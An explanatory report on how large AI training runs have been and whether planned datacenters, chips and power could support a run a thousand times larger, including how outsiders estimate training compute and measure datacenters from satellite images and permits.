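# Planned AI datacenters and whether training runs can grow a thousandfold

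## What a thousandfold larger training run would require

AI developers train their largest models in datacenters, which are buildings or groups of buildings full of specialized chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Training takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, and much recent progress has come from using more of them on each model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and datacenters, estimates that the amount of arithmetic used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its *Trends in AI* reports a total increase of about 10,000-fold over that period, so a thousandfold increase has already happened within a few years.

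Whether training runs can grow a thousandfold again is less clear, because they are already so large. Developers and their suppliers are building datacenters considerably larger than any operating today. How large a single training run those datacenters could support depends on chips, electricity, money and data. The first step is to choose a baseline run and calculate what a run a thousand times larger would need.

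### How a cluster trains a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model works through text and other data in small pieces called tokens and predicts what comes next. The training software compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts every parameter in the way that would have made the prediction slightly better. It repeats this many thousands of times, each time on a new batch of data. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the software adjusts the parameters according to how well it did. Running a trained model, for users or for research, is called inference, and it competes with training for the same chips.

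A single chip would take too long to do the training, so the developer splits the work across a training cluster, which is the set of chips that work together on one run, at one site or several. Some chips hold different parts of the model, and others hold copies that process different parts of the batch. After every step, the copies must exchange results so that they stay identical. Chips therefore spend part of their time waiting for one another, as well as for data from memory, and a single failure can hold up thousands of them.

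The unit of all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition. Training compute means all the FLOP that go into training one model, in pretraining and reinforcement learning together unless the text says otherwise. Manufacturers state a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and no real run reaches it. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run does achieve. For large runs spread over many chips, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its model database, gives a typical range of 30–50%, and analysts often assume 40%. These quantities make up the formula on which most public estimates of large runs rest:

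training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds of training

The H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, has a peak of about 1e15 FLOP per second (1e15 is a 1 followed by 15 zeros). At 40% utilization, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 4e19 FLOP per second. A training run of three and a half months, or about 9.1 million seconds, would therefore use about 3.6e26 FLOP.

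Training compute can also be estimated by counting the operations inside the model. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe both methods. Each parameter requires about 2 FLOP per token when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about 4 more when the software calculates how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8e25 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active parameters count. Unlike the first method, this formula makes it clear that a run with a thousand times more FLOP needs a larger model, more data (or more passes over the same data), or both, and not just more hardware.

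The figures that follow all depend on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each value in a calculation, because precision affects the chip's peak speed. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. An H100 therefore has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second in BF16 and 2e15 in FP8. Epoch AI does not adjust its records of training compute for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. A developer that moved from BF16 to FP8 could double its recorded training compute on the same chips in the same time. This is a real gain if the model learns equally well at the lower precision, but a small part of any thousandfold increase may come from switching to less precise operations.

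### Three baselines

A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, or three factors of ten. How large the resulting training run would be depends on which run is the baseline, and the plausible baselines differ widely in size.

Older discussions usually take GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as their reference point. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1e25 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* relays a leaked account that the training used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. A training run a thousand times larger would take about 2e28 FLOP.

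The largest training run in Epoch AI's public figures produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5e26 FLOP, so a run a thousand times larger would need about 5e29 FLOP.

Developers have almost certainly trained larger models since then, but they do not publish how much compute they used. One outside estimate for the largest models of 2026 is about 1.3e27 FLOP for pretraining alone, roughly what 200,000 H100s would deliver in three months at FP8 precision. A thousand times that is 1.3e30 FLOP.

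The highest target is 65 times the lowest. Someone who says planned datacenters will allow training runs a thousand times larger than GPT-4's may therefore agree with someone who says runs can't grow a thousandfold from today's level.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and about $490 million, but warns that the company statements behind these numbers are vague. If nothing else changed, a run a thousand times larger would use 310 terawatt-hours and cost $490 billion. A real run would use newer chips, which do far more work per dollar and per watt.

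### From FLOP to chips and gigawatts

Clusters contain many kinds of AI chip, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed. A site measured this way may well contain no H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its datacenter estimates, compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and sets one H100 at 1.979e15 operations per second.

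The same document says that, as far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. One H100-equivalent with a peak FP8 speed of 2e15 FLOP per second performs 6.3e21 FLOP in three months (7.9 million seconds) at 40% utilization. Dividing each target by that number gives the cluster size in H100-equivalents.

| Baseline | Training compute (FLOP) | A thousand times that | H100-equivalents, three-month run | Facility power |
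|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2e25 | 2e28 | 3.2 million | 1.5 GW |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 5e29 | 80 million | 38 GW |
| Largest 2026 models, outside estimate | 1.3e27 | 1.3e30 | 206 million | 98 GW |

The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). A three-month training run with a thousand times GPT-4's compute would have needed about a sixth of them. With a thousand times Grok 4's compute, it would need four times as many chips as existed, and with a thousand times the 2026 estimate, ten times as many.

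The last column of the table gives facility power in gigawatts (GW). Facility power is the draw of the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. People often confuse it with IT power, which is the draw of the computing equipment alone. By default, Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 times for other operators. One gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes.

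The table converts chips to gigawatts at 2.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the ratio projected for a site in Shackelford County, Texas, that is part of the Stargate project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected the site to hold 4.2 million H100-equivalents on 2 GW of facility power by the end of 2028. The power figure is based on statements by the site's developer. Epoch AI projected the chip count from the planned power and the trend in the energy efficiency of chips. Most of the other Stargate sites have nearly the same ratio, but this is weak confirmation because their ratios depend on the same trend.

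A site's stage of development also matters. Announced capacity may never be built, capacity under construction has visible work on the ground, and operational capacity has power and running chips. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* listed the site as under construction with no IT power online, and had lowered the projection to 3.6 million H100-equivalents. If facility power stays at 2 GW, that is 1.8 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt.

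The calculation depends heavily on chips that nobody has installed yet. The first Stargate site, already operating about 20 km away at Abilene, uses Nvidia's current Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives it 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts of IT power. With the 1.2 gigawatts of facility power that Epoch AI projected for the completed site, the ratio is about 0.85 million per gigawatt, less than half of what the table assumes. The ratio would be lower still with actual H100s, which need 1.7 kilowatts each by the method in Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate. That method multiplies 700 watts per chip by 2.03 for the other computing hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and losses.

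### What would change the answer

The next table repeats the calculation with one assumption changed at a time. All figures are gigawatts of facility power.

| Assumption | 2e28 FLOP | 5e29 FLOP | 1.3e30 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above: FP8, 40% utilization, three months, 2.1 million per GW | 1.5 | 38 | 98 |
| FP4 instead of FP8 | 0.8 | 19 | 49 |
| BF16 instead of FP8 | 3.0 | 75 | 196 |
| Six months instead of three | 0.8 | 19 | 49 |
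| 30% utilization | 2.0 | 50 | 131 |
| 50% utilization | 1.2 | 30 | 78 |
| Shackelford as projected in July 2026 | 1.8 | 44 | 114 |
| Chips as at Abilene today | 3.7 | 93 | 243 |
| Actual H100s | 5.4 | 135 | 351 |

Training in FP4 would halve the number of chips needed if the chips run it twice as fast as FP8 and developers can train a good model with so few bits. Developers can make this gain only once. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink number formats below the 8 or 4 bits in common use today. Gains from higher utilization are also limited, since even a run at 100% would need two-fifths as many chips as a run at 40%.

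Doubling the length of a training run halves the number of chips it needs, but doesn't reduce the electricity bill, since half the chips draw power for twice as long. A longer run also keeps the cluster occupied for longer, and the developer finishes with a model built on older hardware and methods than those of a rival who started later. Epoch AI bases its analysis of the longest sensible run on this opportunity cost.

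Gains in chip efficiency are the only item that can keep compounding. Epoch AI gives two rates for the energy efficiency of leading chips: an improvement of about 40% a year, and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. At these rates, two more years of progress beyond the chips planned for Shackelford would reduce the 98 GW to between 50 and 59 GW.

The choice of baseline affects a target more than any one of these changes does. Under almost every assumption, a large single site could handle the GPT-4 target. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, December 2025) projected that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin could do over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month in 16-bit arithmetic by the end of 2027. That makes 675 runs over three months, or about 1,350 with FP8, which is enough for a single run a thousand times the size of GPT-4.

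The other two targets need more power than any one planned site would have. Fairwater Wisconsin is also the largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, at about 2.26 GW of IT power in 2028, or some 2.7 GW for the whole facility. It would take 14 sites of that size to supply 38 GW, and 36 to supply 98 GW. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks, which hold perhaps half of the world's AI computing capacity, have 19.6 GW of facility power in total today. A training run a thousand times larger than those of Grok 4 or the 2026 models would therefore require a cluster spread over many large sites, much better chips, or most likely some of each.

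### How long a thousandfold takes at different rates

A quantity that grows by a constant factor g each year takes ln(1000) ÷ ln(g) years to grow a thousandfold. People arguing about the future of training repeatedly cite four measured growth rates, which give very different numbers of years.

| Growth | What grew at this rate | Years to a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 4.3 |
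| Doubling every seven months (3.3× a year) | Computing capacity of the largest single datacenter, since August 2024 | 5.8 |
| 2.5× a year | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 7.5 |
| 1.49× a year | Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 17 |

The seven-month doubling time comes from Epoch AI's record of individual sites, and its *Trends in AI* gives the other three rates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in training compute is fourfold to sixfold a year, so the 4.3 years estimated for a thousandfold increase could be anywhere from 3.9 to 5.0.

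Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, has the slowest growth rate. A developer that never raised its budget and only bought better chips would have to wait seventeen years for a thousandfold larger run. Getting there sooner would require more money or longer runs. If training compute grew fivefold a year, price-performance would improve about 5.5-fold over the 4.3 years needed. Without longer runs, spending per run would have to rise about 180-fold, from Grok 4's $490 million to nearly $90 billion.

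The table excludes algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Such improvements might give a developer the benefit of a thousandfold larger run without a thousand times the FLOP, but the run itself would not have grown, and datacenters have to supply the physical growth.

The date of a thousandfold increase depends on the baseline as well as the growth rate. At fivefold growth a year, it arrives in mid-2027 counting from the release of GPT-4, in late 2029 from Grok 4, and in late 2030 from a model of mid-2026. At 2.5× a year, the dates are autumn 2030, early 2033 and about the end of 2033. If a baseline run were actually three times its estimated size, the target would require three times as many chips, but at fivefold growth it would arrive only eight months later.

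Developers also cannot simply keep scaling training runs the way they have. Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run had historically grown 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold. A thousandfold increase in the same proportions would require about 16 times as many chips, each 6 times as fast, running for 10 times as long, so a three-month run would last almost two and a half years. If developers instead kept runs at three months, with the same balance between chip count and speed, they would need about 65 times as many chips, each about 15 times as fast.

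## How large the biggest training runs have been

Outsiders estimated all three baselines, because the leading developers rarely say how much compute they use. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its flagship model of September 2026, gives dozens of benchmark scores but no figure for training compute. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models that it thought had used at least 1e25 FLOP each. It had high-precision estimates for nine of them and gave no number for eight.

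### How outsiders estimate a run

The most direct way to estimate a training run's compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, utilization and running time. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1e14 FLOP per second in BF16, so the cluster would have performed about 6.4e25 FLOP in 95 days at full speed. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 implies utilization of about a third, near the low end of the usual range. Utilization of 30% for 90 days would give 1.8e25, and 50% for 100 days would give 3.4e25, so if the leak is accurate, the estimate is probably off by less than a factor of two. Hardware estimates are much less reliable when the chip count or duration is a guess. On recent chips, not knowing the numerical precision adds another factor of two of uncertainty.

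Counting operations, as 6 × active parameters × tokens, requires no guess about utilization. Epoch AI prefers this method when there is enough information, but for closed models there usually isn't. Outsiders can try to infer the parameter count from a model's price and speed, but they have very little evidence about the number of tokens. The token count matters just as much, because developers now often train a model of the same size on far more data. Epoch AI's example is Meta's Llama 3 70B, which was trained on far more data than Llama 2 70B. When developers expect heavy use of a model, they can save money by training a smaller one for longer, because each answer then costs less.

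Sometimes a company reveals roughly what a model cost. Dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. At $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million H100-hours, or about 2.2e25 FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilization. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI used this to derive a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, a ninefold range. It's also often unclear whether such a remark includes experiments before the final run.

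When nothing else is available, analysts estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI used models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve of score against training compute for each benchmark. For a model whose compute was undisclosed, it read off the compute matching the model's score on each curve and took the median. To test the method, it left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0e24.

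The method is probably less accurate for the newest models than that test suggests, because the curves assume that every developer gets about the same performance from the same number of FLOP. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, a small AI developer, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP. An outsider who judged Magic's model by its scores would have overestimated its compute about fiftyfold. Epoch AI also declined to use the method for models with heavy reinforcement learning, since their scores may relate to training compute differently.

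| Method | What an outsider needs to know | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and duration | Chips, length of run, precision, utilization | Within 3× if the developer discloses the details, 10× or more if they are guesses |
| Parameters and tokens | Active parameters, tokens, passes over the data | Within 3× if the developer discloses both |
| Cost | Training cost, price of a chip-hour, utilization | About 3× either way for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
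| Benchmark scores | Scores of this model and of models with known compute | 2.2× on average, up to 5×, and more if the methods are unusual |

Epoch AI labels each entry in its database as confident, likely or speculative, meaning that the 90% interval extends by a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, in either direction. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, gives examples of each. An estimate is confident if it comes from a technical paper that reports 30,000 H100s running for 45 days, likely if it comes from a detailed leak or the size of a datacenter, and speculative if it comes from a comparison with other models of similar ability.

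These bands are very wide compared with the differences people argue about. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, because the hardware details are secondhand. Taken literally, the speculative band would put GPT-4 anywhere from 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP, a range that includes the estimate for Grok 4. The real uncertainty about GPT-4 is surely smaller, and Epoch AI's list of large models rates the same estimate one confidence level higher.

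### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

For almost two years after GPT-4, no known model used five times as much compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset to pass 1e26 FLOP. Developers had spent 2024 building clusters of about 100,000 H100s, and xAI trained Grok 3 on one of them. Running such a cluster for three months at 40% utilization in BF16 gives 3.2e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6e26 FLOP, based on statements by xAI and Elon Musk about the hardware and training time. That is 22 times GPT-4's compute, 23 months after GPT-4's release, or growth of about fivefold a year.

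OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month, after a run that was probably of similar scale, but estimates of its compute vary widely. Epoch AI estimated 6.4e25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI uses $200 million as an illustrative pretraining cost for GPT-4.5, but also expects the true cost to have been slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At Grok 4's rate of about 1e18 FLOP per dollar, those costs imply between 2e26 and nearly 5e26 FLOP, three to seven times the benchmark-based estimate. The higher range seems more believable, because many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and estimates based on benchmark scores will be too low for a model that scores badly for its size.

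The compute estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is less disputed. Epoch AI puts it at 5e26 FLOP, about 9% above its figure for Grok 3, but the error in either figure is far larger than that difference. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled up, which gave 246 million H100-hours. To perform 5e26 FLOP in that time, the chips would have needed to run at about 57% of their BF16 peak, which is above the usual range, or 28% of their FP8 peak. At 40% of the BF16 peak, the total would be 3.5e26 FLOP.

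Another outside calculation gives about 4e26 FLOP. It assumes that xAI spent as much chip time on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, but that the chips performed only a fifth to a third as many FLOP per hour during reinforcement learning. The model spends much of that phase generating attempts, and the chips then mostly wait for data from memory. Doubling a run's chip time this way therefore adds only a fifth to a third to its FLOP.

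### Why GPT-5 was smaller

OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 5e25 FLOP, only 2.4 times as much as GPT-4, and thinks GPT-4.5 very likely used more.

In Epoch AI's explanation, most language models until 2024 got about a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in all later training. Around September 2024, researchers learned how to effectively use much more reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer. Tripling the compute used after pretraining then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on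 later training could now get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training.

This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. According to Epoch AI, the company didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself because there wasn't enough time. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per attempt on a large model, and it needs many experiments and a large supply of good tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI applied as much reinforcement learning as it could to a smaller model.

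A chip shortage also played a part. Transformer cites an estimate by Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Continuing the hundredfold pattern would have tied up about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them for its users and experiments. The two explanations are broadly compatible, and both describe temporary conditions. Substituting reinforcement learning for pretraining can save compute only while reinforcement learning is a small part of the budget, and by one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months. Epoch AI concluded that this growth couldn't last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

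From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the training compute of OpenAI's flagship model grew about 1.4-fold a year, while that of the largest known runs grew about fivefold a year. The largest runs did not always produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, counting experiments and final runs together, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

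A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's. If it should, some recent flagship models had larger training runs than they appear to have had.

### The largest models of 2026

Grok 4 appears to be the largest training run Epoch AI has recorded. Epoch AI's summary of its data, which links to a survey from July 2026, still lists it as the largest known run. The summary may be out of date, since the datacenter it lists as the largest has less than half the capacity of the one at the top of Epoch AI's list in November. The lack of a larger recorded run is also weak evidence about what developers have trained, because the database can only include a model if there is information to base an estimate on.

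The outside estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest 2026 models is based on the assumption that each leading developer had 1 to 2 GW of computing capacity in late 2025 and could use about 300 MW of it to pretrain one model. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either cluster has a peak speed of about 4e20 FLOP per second in FP8, so three months at 40% utilization gives 1.3e27 FLOP. Training a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters on 160 trillion tokens would take about that much compute. According to the same source, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably a run of this size, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly was.

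No developer has confirmed the 300 MW, the three months or the use of FP8. FP8 is an inference based partly on Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which run FP8 4.4 times as fast as BF16, compared with twice as fast on current chips. If developers still pretrained in BF16, the figure would fall to about 6e26, barely more than Grok 4's.

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest training run to date and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). So Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 came true. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* adds that they were Grace Blackwell GPUs and quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called the run "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs."

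Each of these GPUs has a peak speed of about 5e15 FLOP per second in FP8. A hundred thousand of them, running for three months at 40% utilization, would perform 1.6e27 FLOP. The total would be 1.2e27 at 30% utilization, 2.0e27 at 50%, and 0.8e27 in BF16 at 40%. The FP8 result at 40% agrees well with the estimate from electricity, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because only the chip counts, equivalent to 200,000 and 250,000 H100s, are independent. The two calculations share every other assumption. The weakest shared assumption is the length of the run, because OpenAI has not disclosed it and the result is proportional to it.

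OpenAI's total computing capacity sets a rough ceiling on the size of its training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had used all of it to train one model for three months, the run would have reached 1.3e28 to 1.9e28 FLOP. The runs estimated for 2026 would need about a tenth of that, so OpenAI had enough compute for them, or even for a run two or three times larger.

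The 2026 runs seem to have come slightly earlier than expected. According to Transformer, You expected in the autumn of 2025 that there would be no pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027. That September, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with that much compute before June 2027. If OpenAI trained Astra for three months in FP8, it passed 1e27 FLOP by September 2026.

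In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The sudden change is consistent with a jump in compute, but better methods and better data also reduce loss, so loss alone doesn't show how many FLOP went into a model.

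### The fivefold trend and its parts

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, for language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Its estimate was still 5× in November 2026. In May 2025 it was using 4.6×, which is within the interval. At 5× a year, compute takes 5.7 years to grow 10,000-fold, the total growth since 2020, which suggests that the record contains little from 2026.

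Whether growth kept pace in 2026 therefore depends on the outside estimates. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach about 3.3e27 FLOP by September 2026. Astra would have used about that much compute if its run lasted six months, and half as much if it lasted three. On present evidence, growth over the last year could have been anywhere from under threefold to fivefold.

Epoch AI attributes the growth to more chips, longer runs and better chips. The cost of a training run has risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which together give about 5.2-fold growth in compute. The split between number of chips, run length and chip speed is less certain. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5, among 38 of the largest language models since 2020. Dividing overall growth of 5-fold a year by 1.4 leaves about 3.6-fold for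 the hardware. If each chip's speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips must have grown about 2.5-fold.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the fivefold trend |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 2.5× (the remainder) | 58% |
| Faster chips, including lower precision | 1.41× | 21% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 21% |

The shares are logarithmic so that they add up to the whole. Epoch AI itself credits longer runs with about a third of all scaling since 2018. That matches the slower growth in chip numbers (1.69-fold a year) and faster growth in run length (1.53-fold) given earlier, but those rates combine to only 3.6-fold a year, which is slower than the recent trend.

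### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Epoch AI concludes that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because the better methods and hardware available to a run that starts later outweigh the extra compute from starting earlier.

A developer with a fixed release date has to decide how early to start training. Starting earlier allows a longer run but means using older algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic progress is worth 3× a year and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35× a year, which together come to about 12% a month. Starting a month earlier adds 50% to the compute of a two-month run, far more than the 12% lost, but only 10% to that of a ten-month run, which is less than the loss. The value of a run of T years is proportional to T × e^(−rT), where r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4, so the best length is T = 1/r, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's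 interval for the best length is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

By the same formula, a six-month run still gets about 94% of the value of the best one, and a three-month run gets 67%. Developers therefore have reason to stop well before the limit, particularly if they could earn money by using their chips for inference.

If run lengths kept growing 1.4-fold a year, they would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. On that path, the largest runs would have lasted about seven months by the time OpenAI released Astra, and Astra's training compute would be about 3.7e27 FLOP. Most outside estimates assume a three-month run, which would then be far too short.

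Epoch AI notes that its calculation leaves out rising budgets, because a developer can, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. It also treats progress as smooth, although new chips and methods arrive in jumps. The result depends most on the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved 2× a year, the best run length would be a year, and at 6× it would be under six months. If better methods are behind much of the recent fall in OpenAI's loss, the limit may already be shorter than nine months.

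If runs stopped getting longer and hardware kept growing as before, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. A thousandfold increase would then take 5.4 years instead of 4.3. If longer runs supplied a third of the growth, as Epoch AI estimated for the period since 2018, the rate would fall to 2.9-fold and the increase would take 6.4 years. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites. To maintain fivefold growth, they would have to increase the number of chips per run about 3.5-fold every year, compared with 2.5-fold until now.

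## What satellite images and permits show is being built

The buildings that house so many chips are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI, which traced the sites' outlines on satellite images, the Stargate site at Abilene covers about 3.5 square kilometers, and Hyperion, which Meta is building in Louisiana, covers about 11. Outsiders can therefore watch the construction without relying on company announcements.

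### How to measure a datacenter from outside

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, then looks for them in satellite images. Unlike a warehouse, an AI datacenter has large cooling units around it or on its roof, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had datacenters in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers scanned images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

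The cooling units reveal the most, because almost all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat that the site has to remove. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

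The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. An image of a Google building in Omaha shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The method gives 210.5 MW of cooling for these towers. A permit document lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Permits can also show what a company plans to build, which satellite images can't. A company normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application gives their number and size. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, although this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites. Some applications include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

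When a company discloses its chips, Epoch AI can calculate a site's power and computing capacity more reliably. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a stock market filing on the first cluster at Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The filing lists about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors drawing 210 MW. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power, and at about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the cluster has the computing capacity of 278,000 H100s. An image from the month before the cluster opened shows 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, so the two methods roughly agree.

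Usually nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, so Epoch AI estimates the site's power first, then assumes that it holds whatever chips its owner was buying one quarter earlier. Figures for computing capacity are therefore less certain than figures for power. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI revised its view in November 2026 of which chips Huawei had installed at its Wuhu site, and cut its estimate of the site's capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

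Dated satellite images show the construction timeline. After the roof is finished, Epoch AI allows 150 days for fitting out the interior and installing the racks before the datacenter starts operating, and longer if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet.

### How wrong the estimates can be

In principle, the cooling method could be off by a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how hard it runs. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its results fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had tuned the method on the same figures, so the test was slightly generous. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

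Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the first building at 369 MW. The method doesn't work on standard Amazon datacenters because they have no obvious external cooling.

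It is also hard to tell from above whether a finished building is running. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had reached 760,000 H100-equivalents in May. At the end of August, a drone filmed the site in infrared. The roof vents were warm on only four of the six tents Meta had put up beside one of its gas power plants, and about 69% of the plant's turbine capacity was running. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now puts the site at 419,000 H100-equivalents until August and 536,000 after that. The original estimate for May was 1.8 times the revised one, though Epoch AI expects its figures for the largest sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value four times out of five.

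Official records can lag behind the images too. In April 2026, campaign groups sued over the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power SpaceXAI's datacenters across the state line. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, the groups believed there were 33 turbines, and the state regulator later confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some of the difference may be due to turbines that arrived between the counts.

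The database covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity when it opened in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of capacity. The estimate was 46% by early December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The missing capacity matters less here than its size suggests, because Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first and much of the rest is probably in datacenters under 100 MW. Epoch AI could still have missed a large site outside the United States.

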